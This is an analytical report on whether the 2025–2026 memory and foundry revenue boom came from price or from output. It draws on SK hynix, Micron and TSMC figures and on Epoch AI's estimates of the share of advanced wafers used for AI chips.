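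SK hynix's accounts show a similar pattern, though less precisely. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, revenue rose from 24.4 trillion won to 104.6 trillion won and operating profit from 11.4 trillion won to 83.3 trillion won (SK hynix, 2026). Revenue grew by 328% (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*), and the operating margin rose from 47% to 80%. Operating costs rose by 63%, but these include research, administration and staff pay, which can grow with profits even if the factories make nothing extra. Even if the whole 63% reflected higher output, price and product mix would account for two-thirds of the growth in revenue.

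Utilisation is a simpler check, because a company whose factories are full can sell more chips only by drawing down stocks, improving its process or adding equipment. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm that tracks memory prices, found that DRAM suppliers' stocks were at historic lows in the second quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). Suppliers could therefore no longer rely on drawing down stocks, the fastest way to increase shipments.

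### Contract prices in the memory boom

Memory prices and output were both rising before the boom. Quartr's *SK hynix (000660) Q3 2025 earnings summary* reports that SK Hynix's DRAM shipments in bits and its average DRAM price each rose by a high single-digit percentage in the third quarter of 2025. Shipments then slowed, and revenue growth came mainly from higher prices. SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025) reports that in November TrendForce saw the industry entering a price-driven phase.

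TrendForce mostly publishes contract prices, which memory makers negotiate with large customers, usually for a quarter at a time. "Conventional" DRAM means all DRAM except HBM. The next table compares changes in these prices with revenue for the whole DRAM industry.

| Quarter | DRAM revenue ($ billion) | Change in revenue | Change in conventional DRAM contract prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | about 41 | | |
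| Q4 2025 | about 53 | 29% | 45–50% |
| Q1 2026 | 97 | about 81% | 90–95% (forecast) |
| Q2 2026 | 155 | 60% | sharp rise |
| Q3 2026 | 193 | 25% | 13–18% (forecast) |
| Q4 2026 | | | 10–15% (forecast) |

The 2026 revenue figures come from TrendForce, as reported by Evertiq and in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The 2025 figures are estimates. I-Connect007 puts Micron's fourth-quarter DRAM revenue at $11.98 billion and its market share at 22.4%, which implies a market of about $53 billion. Evertiq (2026) reports growth of 29.4% from the previous quarter.

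Dividing revenue by contract prices gives an implausible figure for the change in output. At the midpoint of each range, contract prices rose by a factor of 2.8 over Q4 2025 and Q1 2026, while revenue rose by a factor of only 2.3. Output would have had to fall by 18%, but in the fourth quarter SK Hynix's shipments rose slightly and Micron's fell by only about 4%, according to I-Connect007.

This is because companies didn't receive the headline price on everything they sold. Micron's average DRAM price rose by only about 17% in the fourth quarter because it had settled its contracts earlier than its Korean competitors. SK Hynix's rose by a mid-20s percentage because it sold more HBM, whose price was steadier. The higher contract prices reached company revenue later. In Micron's quarter to May 2026, its average DRAM price rose by a little over 60% and its NAND price by about 80%, according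 to *Micron postQ* (Ansari and Garg, 2026).

By the third quarter, the gap had reversed. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast a rise of 13–18% in conventional DRAM contract prices. A few days later, Li (2026) reported in *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* that suppliers were signalling increases of around 30%. SK Hynix's average DRAM price rose by a percentage in the high 20s, partly because the company had started shipping HBM4, a more expensive generation of HBM.

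TrendForce's forecasts also changed too quickly to use as a deflator. In October 2025, *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the expected fourth-quarter price increase from 8–13% to 18–23%, and a month later the forecast was 45–50%. For the first quarter of 2026, *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) raised the forecast from 55–60% to 90–95%. Contract prices are a useful early sign of where the market is heading, but the number of bits sold is a better starting point for working out how much of past revenue growth came from price.

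### How much of the memory boom was price

SK Hynix's finance chief told analysts in October 2026 that the demand suppliers could meet would grow about as fast in 2027 as in 2026, by a percentage in the mid-20s for DRAM and the high teens for NAND. Because supply is the limit, these are in effect estimates of bit growth for the whole market. Taking bit growth as 25% for DRAM and 18% for NAND, and dividing it out of forecast revenue growth for 2026, leaves the growth that doesn't come from selling more bits.

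| | Revenue factor | Quantity factor | Price and mix factor | Quantity's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM, 2026 (Gartner) | 3.47 | 1.25 | 2.8 | 18% |
| NAND, 2026 (Gartner) | 4.72 | 1.18 | 4.0 | 11% |
| All memory, 2026 (WSTS) | 4.45 | 1.23 | 3.6 | 14% |
| Micron, fiscal 2026 | 3.56 | 1.14 | 3.1 | 10% |

The revenue factors for DRAM and NAND come from Gartner's growth forecasts of 246.6% and 371.9%. The third row uses the later WSTS forecast for memory and an average of the two bit growth rates, weighted by approximate 2025 revenue. The Micron row uses the rise in Micron's cost of goods, from about $22.1 billion to $25.2 billion over the fiscal year, as a stand-in for quantity, so it doesn't depend on SK Hynix's estimates.

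Output therefore accounts for between a tenth and a fifth of the growth in memory revenue, and price and mix for the rest. The result doesn't depend much on the exact bit growth. If DRAM bits had grown by 35%, well above SK Hynix's estimate, price and mix would still account for three-quarters of the growth in DRAM revenue. Gartner's DRAM forecast also looks too low. It implies sales of roughly $560 billion in 2026, but TrendForce had already counted $444 billion in the first three quarters. If revenue were higher and the number of bits were the same, price would account for even more of the growth.

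In dollars, the split depends on which year's prices are used to value the extra bits. At 2025 prices, they would be worth about $53 billion, or 7% of the $793 billion increase that WSTS forecasts. At 2026 prices, they would be worth about $190 billion, or 24%. Both are legitimate answers to slightly different questions, and the logarithmic share of 14% lies between them.

Nobody outside the companies can calculate exactly how much of the change comes from price and how much from product mix. HBM costs more per bit than ordinary DRAM, so a larger share of HBM raises the average price per bit even if no individual price changes. If HBM sold for four times as much per bit and its share of bits went from 8% to 10%, the average price would rise by about 5%, which is very small compared with a factor of 3.6.

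Changes in product mix may even have lowered the average price for part of the year. In October 2025, TrendForce expected ordinary server memory to become more profitable than HBM3E, the generation of HBM then in wide use, during 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix's average price rose less than its competitors' did, which TrendForce attributed to HBM making up a larger share of SK Hynix's bits. HBM4 then raised average prices at both Samsung and SK Hynix in the third quarter. Even if changes in mix added a total of 10% to average memory prices over the year, they would account for about 6% of the growth in revenue, and pure price increases would still account for about four-fifths.

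The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of a public figure for Samsung's growth in bit shipments. TrendForce found that Samsung had the fastest quarterly growth in bit shipments of the three big suppliers in the second quarter. Its DRAM revenue grew by 63% that quarter, and TrendForce describes bit growth for the industry as modest, so most of Samsung's revenue growth probably came from higher prices too.

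Valuing memory at 2025 prices lowers WSTS's forecast for the 2026 chip market from $1,803 billion to about $1,060 billion, and the market's growth from 127% to 34%. Even the 34% isn't all physical output, because the forecast has sales of other chips growing by 38%, and some of that comes from higher prices and more expensive products. TSMC's wafer prices, for example, affect the price of nearly every advanced processor.

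Memory prices also inflate the amounts that cloud companies report spending on data centres. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that the major cloud companies' capital spending will rise by 98% in 2026 and by another 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of it will rise from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. If so, their spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9% in 2027. The 2027 estimate depends on a forecast of memory prices, and such forecasts have been unreliable, but it shows that a large rise in AI spending could be a poor guide to the number of processors or data centres it pays for.

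### Why HBM yields fewer bits per wafer

Bit growth is a fair measure of what memory buyers get, but it understates how much memory makers expanded, because HBM uses more wafer area per bit. An HBM die needs room for thousands of vertical connections to the dies above and below it, which leaves less space for storage. Stacking also creates waste, since one bad die or connection can spoil a whole stack. Micron has said that HBM3E takes about three times as many wafers as standard DDR5 memory to supply the same number of bits with the same process.

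Suppose a company processes 100 wafers, 15 of them for HBM. If a wafer of ordinary DRAM gives one unit of bits and a wafer of HBM gives a third of a unit, output is 85 + 5 = 90 units. The company then expands to 110 wafers and raises HBM's share to 25%. Output rises to about 92 units, an increase of only 2% from 10% more wafers. A new process that stored 20% more bits per wafer would bring the increase to 22%. These numbers are made up, but they show how wafers could grow by 10% and bits by 25% while HBM took up a growing share of capacity.

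AI chips also caused a shortage of memory for phones and PCs. HBM took capacity that would otherwise have gone to conventional memory, as Bajarin explains, and AI servers also increased demand for ordinary DRAM and NAND. Small Taiwanese makers of older memory types filled some of the gap. Revenue at one of them, Nanya, rose 60% in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Evertiq.

SK Hynix's management argued on the October call that supply would not rise in proportion to investment and new fabs, because HBM takes more resources to make and moving to a finer process adds fewer bits than it used to. The technical point is sound, though a memory maker has an interest in persuading investors that a glut isn't coming. Forecasts of bit growth based on its past ratio to investment are therefore likely to be too high while HBM's share is rising.

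Counting HBM stacks instead of bits can overstate growth in output. Some customers planned to switch from stacks of twelve dies to stacks of eight so that they could build more AI accelerators from a limited supply of dies. For example, 960 dies make 80 stacks of twelve or 120 stacks of eight, so the switch would raise stack shipments by 50% without using more dies. Each accelerator would have less memory unless the individual dies stored more. SK Hynix expected larger dies in the next generation to make up for much of the difference.

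### The 2017–2018 boom and the chance of another reversal

Memory prices have collapsed after earlier booms. According to WSTS, memory revenue rose by 61% in 2017 and by 27% in 2018, when phone makers and cloud companies wanted more memory than suppliers could make. Revenue then fell by 33% in 2019, even though the industry shipped more bits than in 2018, so the average price per bit fell by more than 33%. Anyone using revenue to measure output would have wrongly concluded that output had fallen sharply.

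Profits were slow to recover from the reversal. SK Hynix's record operating profit of 6.5 trillion won, set in the third quarter of 2018, stood until the third quarter of 2024, according to a company statement reprinted by TechPowerUp. Its profit in the third quarter of 2026 was almost thirteen times the 2018 peak. The current boom is far larger than the last one, so revenue could also fall further. If memory prices returned to their 2025 level in 2027, memory revenue would fall by two-thirds, from about $1,020 billion to about $350 billion, even with bit output growing by another 23%.

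Suppliers argue that long-term agreements make such a collapse less likely this time. SK Hynix has signed agreements with 14 customers, usually for five years, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. They set a range for prices and require deposits. Micron's long-term liabilities under customer contracts rose from $0.6 billion to $12.9 billion in a single quarter, which suggests that its customers have also paid large deposits. Deposits make it costly to walk away, but these contracts have not yet been through a slump, and a large customer may be able to renegotiate if market prices fall far below the agreed price. The agreements also leave much of the supply exposed to falling prices. If prices held steady for half of a company's output and fell by 60% for the other half, its average price would still fall by 30%.

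The same contracts limit how far prices can rise. TrendForce says price ceilings cover nearly half of the volumes customers buy, which is one reason it expected prices to rise more slowly in the fourth quarter of 2026. It forecast a 15–20% rise in DRAM contract prices including HBM. SK Hynix expected to ship about 25% more DRAM bits than in the third quarter, as new production lines reached full output. If its prices follow TrendForce's forecast, the increase in bits shipped will account for more than half of its DRAM revenue growth that quarter.

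Micron's guidance also leaves little room for another large rise in prices. The company forecast revenue of about $61.5 billion for the quarter to November, 13% more than in the quarter before, with a gross margin of about 86.25%. Its cost of goods sold would then rise by about 20%, more than revenue, which is unusual. Making more HBM could explain some of that increase in costs.

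## TSMC's revenue and the number of wafers behind it

Memory makers give only percentage changes in the bits they ship, so outsiders have to estimate how much of their revenue growth comes from higher output. This is easier to estimate for TSMC, which reports both its revenue and its wafer shipments every quarter. From 2022 to 2025 its revenue grew by 61%, while its wafer shipments fell slightly.

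### Revenue and shipments since 2019

TSMC counts wafers in 12-inch equivalents. It also runs older fabs that use 8-inch wafers, and each 8-inch wafer counts as four-ninths of a 12-inch wafer because it has four-ninths of the area.

| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Wafers shipped (million) | Revenue per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 34.6 | 10.1 | $3,400 |
| 2020 | 45.5 | 12.4 | $3,700 |
| 2021 | 56.8 | 14.2 | $4,000 |
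| 2022 | 75.9 | 15.3 | $5,000 |
| 2023 | 69.3 | 12.0 | $5,800 |
| 2024 | 90.1 | 12.9 | $7,000 |
| 2025 | 122.4 | 15.0 | $8,100 |
| First half of 2026 | 76.1 | 8.5 | $8,900 |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from TSMC's management report for the fourth quarter of 2025, and those for earlier years from its annual reports. Over the six years to 2025, revenue grew by about 23% a year and wafer shipments by about 7%.

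TSMC's revenue and wafer shipments moved in the same direction up to 2022. Revenue more than doubled between 2019 and 2022 while shipments rose by half, so on a logarithmic basis extra wafers account for a little over half of the revenue growth. In the 2023 slump, TSMC shipped 22% fewer wafers, but its revenue fell only 9%. Shipments took two years to recover, and revenue per wafer kept rising throughout.

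The 16% rise in shipments in 2025 is a poor guide to how fast TSMC can add capacity. The company shipped 15.3 million wafers in 2022, so it must have owned enough equipment to make about that many, and at least a fifth of that equipment was idle in 2023. Much of the growth after 2023 probably came from putting it back to use. Shipments over four quarters did not pass the 2022 total until early 2026, when they reached 15.9 million, according to Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)* (2026).

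The total also doesn't show a large change in what TSMC was making. The number of wafers made on its most advanced processes grew quickly, while demand for many older processes stayed weak. A forecaster interested in AI chips needs a count of the advanced wafers alone, which TSMC doesn't publish.

### Growth in 2026

TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, 41.2% more than a year earlier. In New Taiwan dollars (NT$), the currency of TSMC's accounts, the increase was 50.9%. *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026) attributes the difference to currency movements. One US dollar was worth NT$29.9 in the third quarter of 2025 and about NT$32.0 a year later, so each dollar of sales converted to 7% more NT$. In 2025, revenue grew faster in US dollars (35.9%) than in NT$ (31.6%). Customers in North America provide about three-quarters of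 TSMC's revenue, and the US dollar figure is usually closer to what buyers paid.

TSMC expects its revenue in US dollars to grow by about 44% in 2026, according to the transcript of its October earnings call in 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026). In July it had forecast slightly above 40%. Its guidance for the fourth quarter is $52.3–54.3 billion, and adding the midpoint to revenue from the first three quarters gives about $176 billion for the year. The 44% growth is far below the 127% that WSTS forecasts for the whole chip market, and somewhat below the 55% it forecasts for logic.

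| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Change on a year earlier | Wafers (million) | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | 35.9 | 41% | 4.17 | 28% |
| Q2 2026 | 40.2 | 34% | 4.34 | 17% |
| Q3 2026 | 46.7 | 41% | | |
| Q4 2026 (guidance) | 53.3 | 58% | | |

The first-quarter shipment figure comes from a presentation by TSMC (2026). Dolphin Research puts second-quarter shipments at 4.336 million wafers, 3.9% more than in the first quarter. Over the first half, TSMC shipped 22% more wafers than a year earlier and received 12% more revenue per wafer. Extra wafers therefore account for a little under two-thirds of the half-year's revenue growth, a much larger share than in the memory industry.

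But 22% overstates the pace of expansion, because the comparison starts from a weak first quarter in 2025, when TSMC shipped 3.26 million wafers. By the third quarter of 2025 the fabs had filled up again and shipments had reached 4.09 million. From then until the second quarter of 2026, shipments grew by 6%, or about 8% at an annual rate, while revenue grew by 21%. Some of the slow growth in shipments may be seasonal, since phone makers stock up for autumn launches.

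TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large, and that customers were raising their requests even as TSMC expanded, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. Yet TSMC's overall utilisation still had room to rise in the second quarter, when it was "slightly higher" than in the first, according to LSEG's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC gave no percentage. This is probably because the average covers both full and half-empty lines. Dolphin Research describes the 3 nm lines as fully loaded, while Wei said on the July call that demand for older processes was "not that strong" outside a few areas such as power management chips and camera sensors.

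TSMC responded partly by moving capacity between processes. It has been converting 5 nm tools in Taiwan to 3 nm production, and it can shift capacity among its 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm lines. This kind of conversion increases the number of 3 nm wafers but not the total number of wafers, and may reduce the total if a 3 nm wafer needs more time on each machine.

TSMC's finance chief said on the call that shipments rose in the third quarter. Most of the extra revenue seems to have come from expensive wafers, since TSMC's newest process, 2 nm, went from 3% to 8% of wafer revenue in one quarter. That process accounts for roughly a third of the revenue increase. If shipments kept growing at 4–5% a quarter, as they did in the first half, they would reach about 17.8 million wafers for the year, 18% more than in 2025. Revenue per wafer would then be about $9,900, up by more than a fifth.

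### How Epoch AI turns revenue into wafers

Each quarter TSMC publishes the share of its wafer revenue that comes from each process node. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its data on the parts that go into AI chips, uses those shares to estimate the number of advanced wafers:

wafers = wafer revenue × the node's share ÷ assumed price per wafer.

Epoch AI assumes a median price of $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer. In the fourth quarter of 2025, for example, 3 nm wafers brought in $8.01 billion. Dividing by $20,000 gives about 400,000 wafers. Adding up the four quarters of each year gives these totals:

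| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm wafer revenue | $14.3 billion | $25.6 billion | 79% |
| 5 nm wafer revenue | $26.8 billion | $38.0 billion | 42% |
| 3 nm wafers | 0.71 million | 1.28 million | 79% |
| 5 nm wafers | 1.53 million | 2.17 million | 42% |
| 3 nm and 5 nm wafers together | 2.25 million | 3.45 million | 54% |

Shipments of advanced wafers therefore grew by 54%, while TSMC's total wafer shipments grew by 16%. Advanced wafers rose from about 17% of TSMC's shipments in 2024 to 23% in 2025. These two nodes matter most for AI because the leading accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all use one or the other. The 5 nm group includes the process TSMC calls 4 nm, which it uses to make Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

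For each node in the table, wafers grow at the same rate as revenue because the formula holds the price per wafer constant. Combined wafers grew 54%, slightly less than the 55% growth in combined revenue, only because 3 nm, which has a higher assumed price, gained share. The method can therefore estimate how many wafers TSMC made in a given year, but its growth rates add no information about volume beyond the revenue figures.

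Epoch AI allows for uncertainty about prices, with a range of $17,000–22,000 per wafer for 3 nm and $16,000–19,000 for 5 nm. The top of both ranges implies that TSMC made about 3.16 million advanced wafers in 2025, and the bottom implies about 3.88 million. Growth from 2024 is 53% or 54% in either case, but only because each calculation uses the same prices for both years, so this stability doesn't show that the growth rate is well established.

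If the average price had risen by 5% between 2024 and 2025, the number of wafers would have grown by 46% (1.535 ÷ 1.05 = 1.46). A shift from 5 nm to 4 nm wafers could have raised the average that much even if neither price changed. Epoch AI lists a median price of $18,500 for 4 nm wafers, almost 6% more than for 5 nm, and the revenue TSMC reports for the 5 nm family includes both. The family's average price may have risen as Nvidia's orders grew.

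Epoch AI estimates world output by dividing TSMC's output by 0.9, assuming that TSMC has about 90% of global capacity at 5 nm and below. It uses the same share in both years, so this step also leaves the growth rate unchanged. If Samsung and Intel expanded more slowly than TSMC, world output grew more slowly than estimated.

### Costlier processes or higher prices

TSMC's revenue per wafer rose by 17% in 2025. Revenue per wafer can rise because TSMC charges more for the same wafer, makes more of the expensive kinds, or sells more non-wafer services.

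The third cause, growth in revenue from sources other than wafers, can explain only one or two percentage points of the 17%. Epoch AI's node revenues, divided by the shares TSMC publishes, imply that wafers brought in about 88% of TSMC's revenue in 2024 and 86% in 2025. Most of the rest came from packaging and services such as making masks, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern. In The Motley Fool's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), TSMC said that advanced packaging was approaching 10% of revenue. Because the $8,100 of revenue per wafer in 2025 includes this other revenue, it overstates the average wafer price, which was about $7,000.

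The shift to costlier processes mattered far more. In 2025, TSMC's 11.6 million wafers on processes other than 3 nm and 5 nm earned about $3,700 each. Replacing one of these with a 3 nm wafer raised revenue by more than $16,000 without changing the wafer count.

The share of the increase that came from this shift depends on how prices changed, which TSMC keeps confidential. The next table shows that share under three assumptions about the average price of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2025.

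| Price rise for 3 nm and 5 nm | Wafers in 2025 | Growth in wafers | Share of the rise in average wafer revenue due to costlier processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.45 million | 54% | about 92% |
| 5% | 3.28 million | 46% | about 75% |
| 10% | 3.13 million | 40% | about 60% |

The last column compares average revenue per wafer in 2024 with what it would have been if TSMC had sold its 2025 mix of wafers at 2024 prices. The rest of the change in revenue per wafer comes mostly from prices, but also from shifts among older processes, which the calculation treats as one group.

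The same calculation can also start from 2022, when 5 nm was TSMC's most advanced process in volume production and brought in 26% of wafer revenue. Assuming wafers were also 88% of total revenue that year, average revenue per wafer, excluding packaging, rose from about $4,400 to $7,000 in three years. The shift to more expensive processes explains about 95% of this increase if prices at the advanced nodes stayed constant, and about three-quarters if they rose by 20%. The shift therefore probably contributed far more than price increases to revenue growing faster than wafer counts after 2022.

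This makes TSMC's growth different from the memory boom. A higher price for the same memory module gives the buyer nothing extra, but a 3 nm wafer holds many more transistors than a 7 nm wafer and takes more work to make. Dividing TSMC's revenue by an index of the average wafer price would therefore remove a real improvement in output. But revenue doesn't measure that improvement accurately either, because TSMC's margins have also risen.

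### SemiAnalysis's count of 3 nm wafers

An independent count of wafers would show how much prices changed. The closest substitute available is SemiAnalysis's estimate of TSMC's 3 nm shipments, which Epoch AI cites as a check on its own numbers.

| 2025 | Epoch AI (thousand wafers) | SemiAnalysis (thousand wafers) | Revenue per wafer implied by SemiAnalysis's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 244 | 215 | $22,700 |
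| Q2 | 302 | 285 | $21,200 |
| Q3 | 332 | 300 | $22,100 |
| Q4 | 400 | 385 | $20,800 |
| Year | 1,278 | 1,185 | $21,600 |

Epoch AI's count is higher than SemiAnalysis's in every quarter, and 8% higher over the year. Epoch AI suggests that its fixed price of $20,000 per wafer may be too low for some quarters, since the average price depends on which customers are buying and which versions of 3 nm they use. If SemiAnalysis's count is right for 2025 and the $20,000 price was right for 2024, then 3 nm shipments grew by 66% instead of 79%, and combined 3 nm and 5 nm shipments grew by 49% instead of 54%.

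However, $20,000 may not have been the right price per wafer for 2024. If SemiAnalysis assumes a higher price for both years, growth would again be near 79%. The revenue per wafer implied by its count fell from $22,700 to $20,800 within 2025, so the two sets of figures don't show a steady price increase. SemiAnalysis's lower count also grew faster during the year, by 79% between the first and fourth quarters, compared with 64% for Epoch AI's.

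The assumption of a fixed price looks weaker in 2026. In the third quarter, 3 nm provided 33% of wafer revenue. If wafers still made up about 85% of total revenue, as they did at the end of 2025, 3 nm revenue was $13.1 billion. At $20,000 a wafer, that would be 655,000 wafers, or 218,000 a month, which is more than TSMC seems to have been able to make. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper report that 3 nm production could reach 180,000 wafers a month by early in the fourth quarter.

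At 180,000 wafers a month, TSMC would have earned about $24,300 per 3 nm wafer. Packaging may have made up a larger share of revenue by then, but even if wafers were only 80% of the total, the price would be about $22,800, still above the top of Epoch AI's range. The true number of wafers was probably lower, since those shipped during the summer had entered the fabs months earlier, and fewer wafers would mean a higher price for each. The newspaper's sources are anonymous and may have missed some production, so this doesn't prove that prices rose. But extending Epoch AI's method into 2026 with the 2025 price would probably overstate 3 nm output by at least 14%.

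### Cost of revenue as a second check

TSMC's cost of revenue (its term for cost of goods sold) gives a second estimate of volume, using the same constant-cost method as for Micron above.

TSMC's gross margin was 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025 (TSMC, 2025) and 66.4% a year later. The cost of revenue therefore fell from 40.5% of sales to 33.6%. In NT$, it rose about 25%, from 401 billion to 502 billion, while sales rose 51%. On the constant-cost assumption, output grew 25% and the price and mix factor was 0.405 ÷ 0.336, or about 1.21.

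In US dollars, the cost of revenue rose by only 17%. Neither currency measures the change in costs perfectly, because TSMC pays its Taiwanese staff and electricity bills in NT$ but buys many of its materials and machines abroad. The exchange rate also raised the gross margin directly. At the previous year's rate, the same dollar sales would have been worth about NT$1,397 billion, and with the same costs in NT$, the margin would have been about 64.1%. The exchange rate could therefore explain up to 2.3 percentage points of the 6.9-point rise in the margin.

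For earlier periods, the wafer counts make it possible to test the method itself.

| Change on a year earlier | Wafers shipped | Cost of revenue (NT$) | Revenue (NT$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 16% | 20% | 32% |
| First half of 2026 | 22% | 8% | 36% |
| Q3 2026 | | 25% | 51% |

Costs did not track wafer shipments closely. They grew faster than shipments in 2025 and much more slowly in the first half of 2026, when the cost per wafer fell by about 11%. The first-half costs are calculated from gross margins of 66.2% in the first quarter (Dolphin Research, *TSM*, 2026) and 67.7% in the second (TSMC, 2026).

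Depreciation is one reason. A chipmaker spreads the cost of a machine over several years, and the yearly charge is the same whether the machine is busy or idle. TSMC's depreciation and amortisation was NT$688 billion in 2025, equal to 45% of its cost of revenue, although some of that was for research equipment. The charge rose by only 4% that year. In the fourth quarter it was 5% lower than a year earlier, while shipments were 16% higher, so depreciation per wafer fell by 18%. Once TSMC has fully written off a machine, it can keep making wafers with it without any further depreciation charge.

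Higher utilisation also makes costs rise by less than output. When a half-empty fab fills up, its owner pays for more chemicals and electricity but not for more machines. TSMC named higher utilisation as one reason for its wider margin in 2025, along with cost improvements. Cost growth therefore underestimates output growth during a recovery. This applies to memory makers too, although the effect is smaller for a company whose factories were already full.

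The 2 nm process had the opposite effect in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC's cost of revenue rose 22% from the second quarter, faster than its sales, as it rapidly increased production of 2 nm wafers on expensive new equipment. The company had warned in July that 2 nm would take 3 to 4 percentage points off its gross margin in the second half of the year. New fabs abroad, where costs are higher, would take off nearly 2 points over 2026. If wafer shipments had grown as fast as costs that quarter, they would have reached 5.3 million, which is hard to believe given that they had grown 4–5% in each of the previous two quarters.

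Costs are a slightly better guide to TSMC's mix of wafers than to the total number. Excluding depreciation, its cost of revenue rose by about 38% in 2025, more than twice as fast as its shipments. Some of the increase came from packaging and the overseas fabs. But advanced wafers need more processing and materials, so rapid growth in 3 nm and 5 nm output would make these costs rise much faster than the total number of wafers. The cost increase is therefore consistent with a 40–54% rise in advanced wafers, but it doesn't narrow that range.

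## How AI chip output can grow faster than wafer output

TSMC shipped 16% more wafers in 2025 than in 2024, and roughly 50% more of the 3 nm and 5 nm wafers that AI chips need. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has meanwhile been growing by about 150% a year. All three rates can be right, because AI chip designers are also taking a larger share of the advanced wafers and getting more computing power from each one:

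AI computing power produced = advanced wafers × share used for AI × computing power per wafer.

Suppose wafer output grows by 20% a year and computing power per wafer grows by 15% a year. AI's share of wafers starts at 12% and doubles each year until it reaches 96%.

| Year | Wafers | Share used for AI | Computing power per wafer | AI computing power | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 12% | 1.00 | 12 | |
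| 1 | 120 | 24% | 1.15 | 33 | 176% |
| 2 | 144 | 48% | 1.32 | 91 | 176% |
| 3 | 173 | 96% | 1.52 | 252 | 176% |
| 4 | 207 | 96% | 1.75 | 348 | 38% |

Factory output grew by 20% a year throughout, but someone who saw only the AI figures might conclude after year 3 that factories can almost triple their output every year, and after year 4 that something had gone badly wrong there. The growth rate of AI chips is therefore a poor guide to factory growth unless AI's share of wafers and the computing power per wafer are also known.

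### How Epoch AI estimated AI's share of supply

Nobody publishes AI's share of advanced wafers, so Epoch AI worked it out from chip sales. It started with its own estimates of how many accelerators Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon sold in 2025, which come mostly from dividing revenue by an estimated price. For Nvidia and AMD it added an allowance for growing inventories, since an unsold chip has used up just as much supply as a sold one. It then converted chips into wafers:

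logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield).

Yield is the share of dies or packages that work. If a chip needs two dies and a wafer has room for 60, the wafer can supply at most 30 chips. With a die yield of 70% and a packaging yield of 95%, a million chips take about 50,000 wafers. Epoch AI gives 50–85% as the typical range of die yields at advanced nodes. In this example, a million chips would take about 70,000 wafers at a 50% die yield and 41,000 at 85%.

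Epoch AI then estimated total supply. For logic, it converted TSMC's revenue into wafers. For CoWoS packaging, it interpolated between analysts' estimates of year-end capacity. It measured HBM in dollars, using Micron's figure of $35 billion for the 2025 market.

A chip sold in early 2025 contains a die made in 2024. Epoch AI assumed that factories make logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. It therefore compared chips shipped in 2025 with logic supply from about September 2024 to August 2025, which it estimated at 3.2–3.5 million wafers. To account for uncertainty in yields, prices, lags and other inputs, it ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which recalculates the result many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges.

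The median shares were over 90% for CoWoS and HBM and about 12% for logic. A later version with revised assumptions, including a shorter lag for logic, put the shares at 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic. It also put the 2024 logic share at 7.1%.

Epoch AI's packaging and memory estimates are fairly close to outside analysts' estimates. TrendForce estimates that Nvidia took 68% of the HBM market in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates 69%. For Nvidia's CoWoS use in 2024, JP Morgan estimates 192,000 wafers and Epoch AI 187,000. Epoch AI doesn't check the logic share this way, and that share also depends on secret yields and wafer prices. But the gap between 10% and 90% is much too large for such errors to explain.

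The bottleneck also moved from CoWoS to HBM during 2025. The four designers' share of CoWoS fell from 99% in the first quarter to 84% in the fourth as TSMC expanded capacity, while their share of HBM rose from about 85% to 97%.

### How much reallocation could add

If AI chips used 12% of advanced wafers in 2025, using all of them for AI chips would raise AI's wafer supply by a factor of 100 ÷ 12, or about 8.3, without any new logic fabs. Starting from 10%, the factor would be 10. Neither increase is achievable in practice, because AI data centres also need ordinary processors and networking chips, many of which use the same processes, and phone and PC makers would have to go without advanced wafers.

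The gain from shifting wafers to AI can also happen only once. When AI chips use all the wafers, their supply can grow only as fast as total wafer output. An eightfold increase in AI's wafers would mean doubling every year for three years, but only about 23% annual growth if spread over ten.

AI designers can afford to outbid other customers for logic wafers. Epoch AI estimates that these wafers accounted for $7.0 billion of the $52.1 billion component cost of the four designers' chips in 2025. Paying twice as much for the wafers would have raised that cost by only 13%.

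Extra logic wafers can't increase AI chip output without packaging (CoWoS) and memory (HBM) to match, though, and AI already uses most of both. Taking the rest would raise output by little more than 10%. Any larger increase would require more packaging lines and more HBM production.

Memory makers can increase HBM output faster than wafer output partly by shifting wafers from ordinary DRAM. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of demand for DRAM bits in 2026. Since HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit, meeting that demand would take a little over a fifth of DRAM wafers. That leaves room to shift more wafers to HBM, but memory makers have less reason to do so now that ordinary DRAM is about as profitable as HBM, or more so. SemiAnalysis expects that buyers would have to pay more than existing contract prices to get extra HBM.

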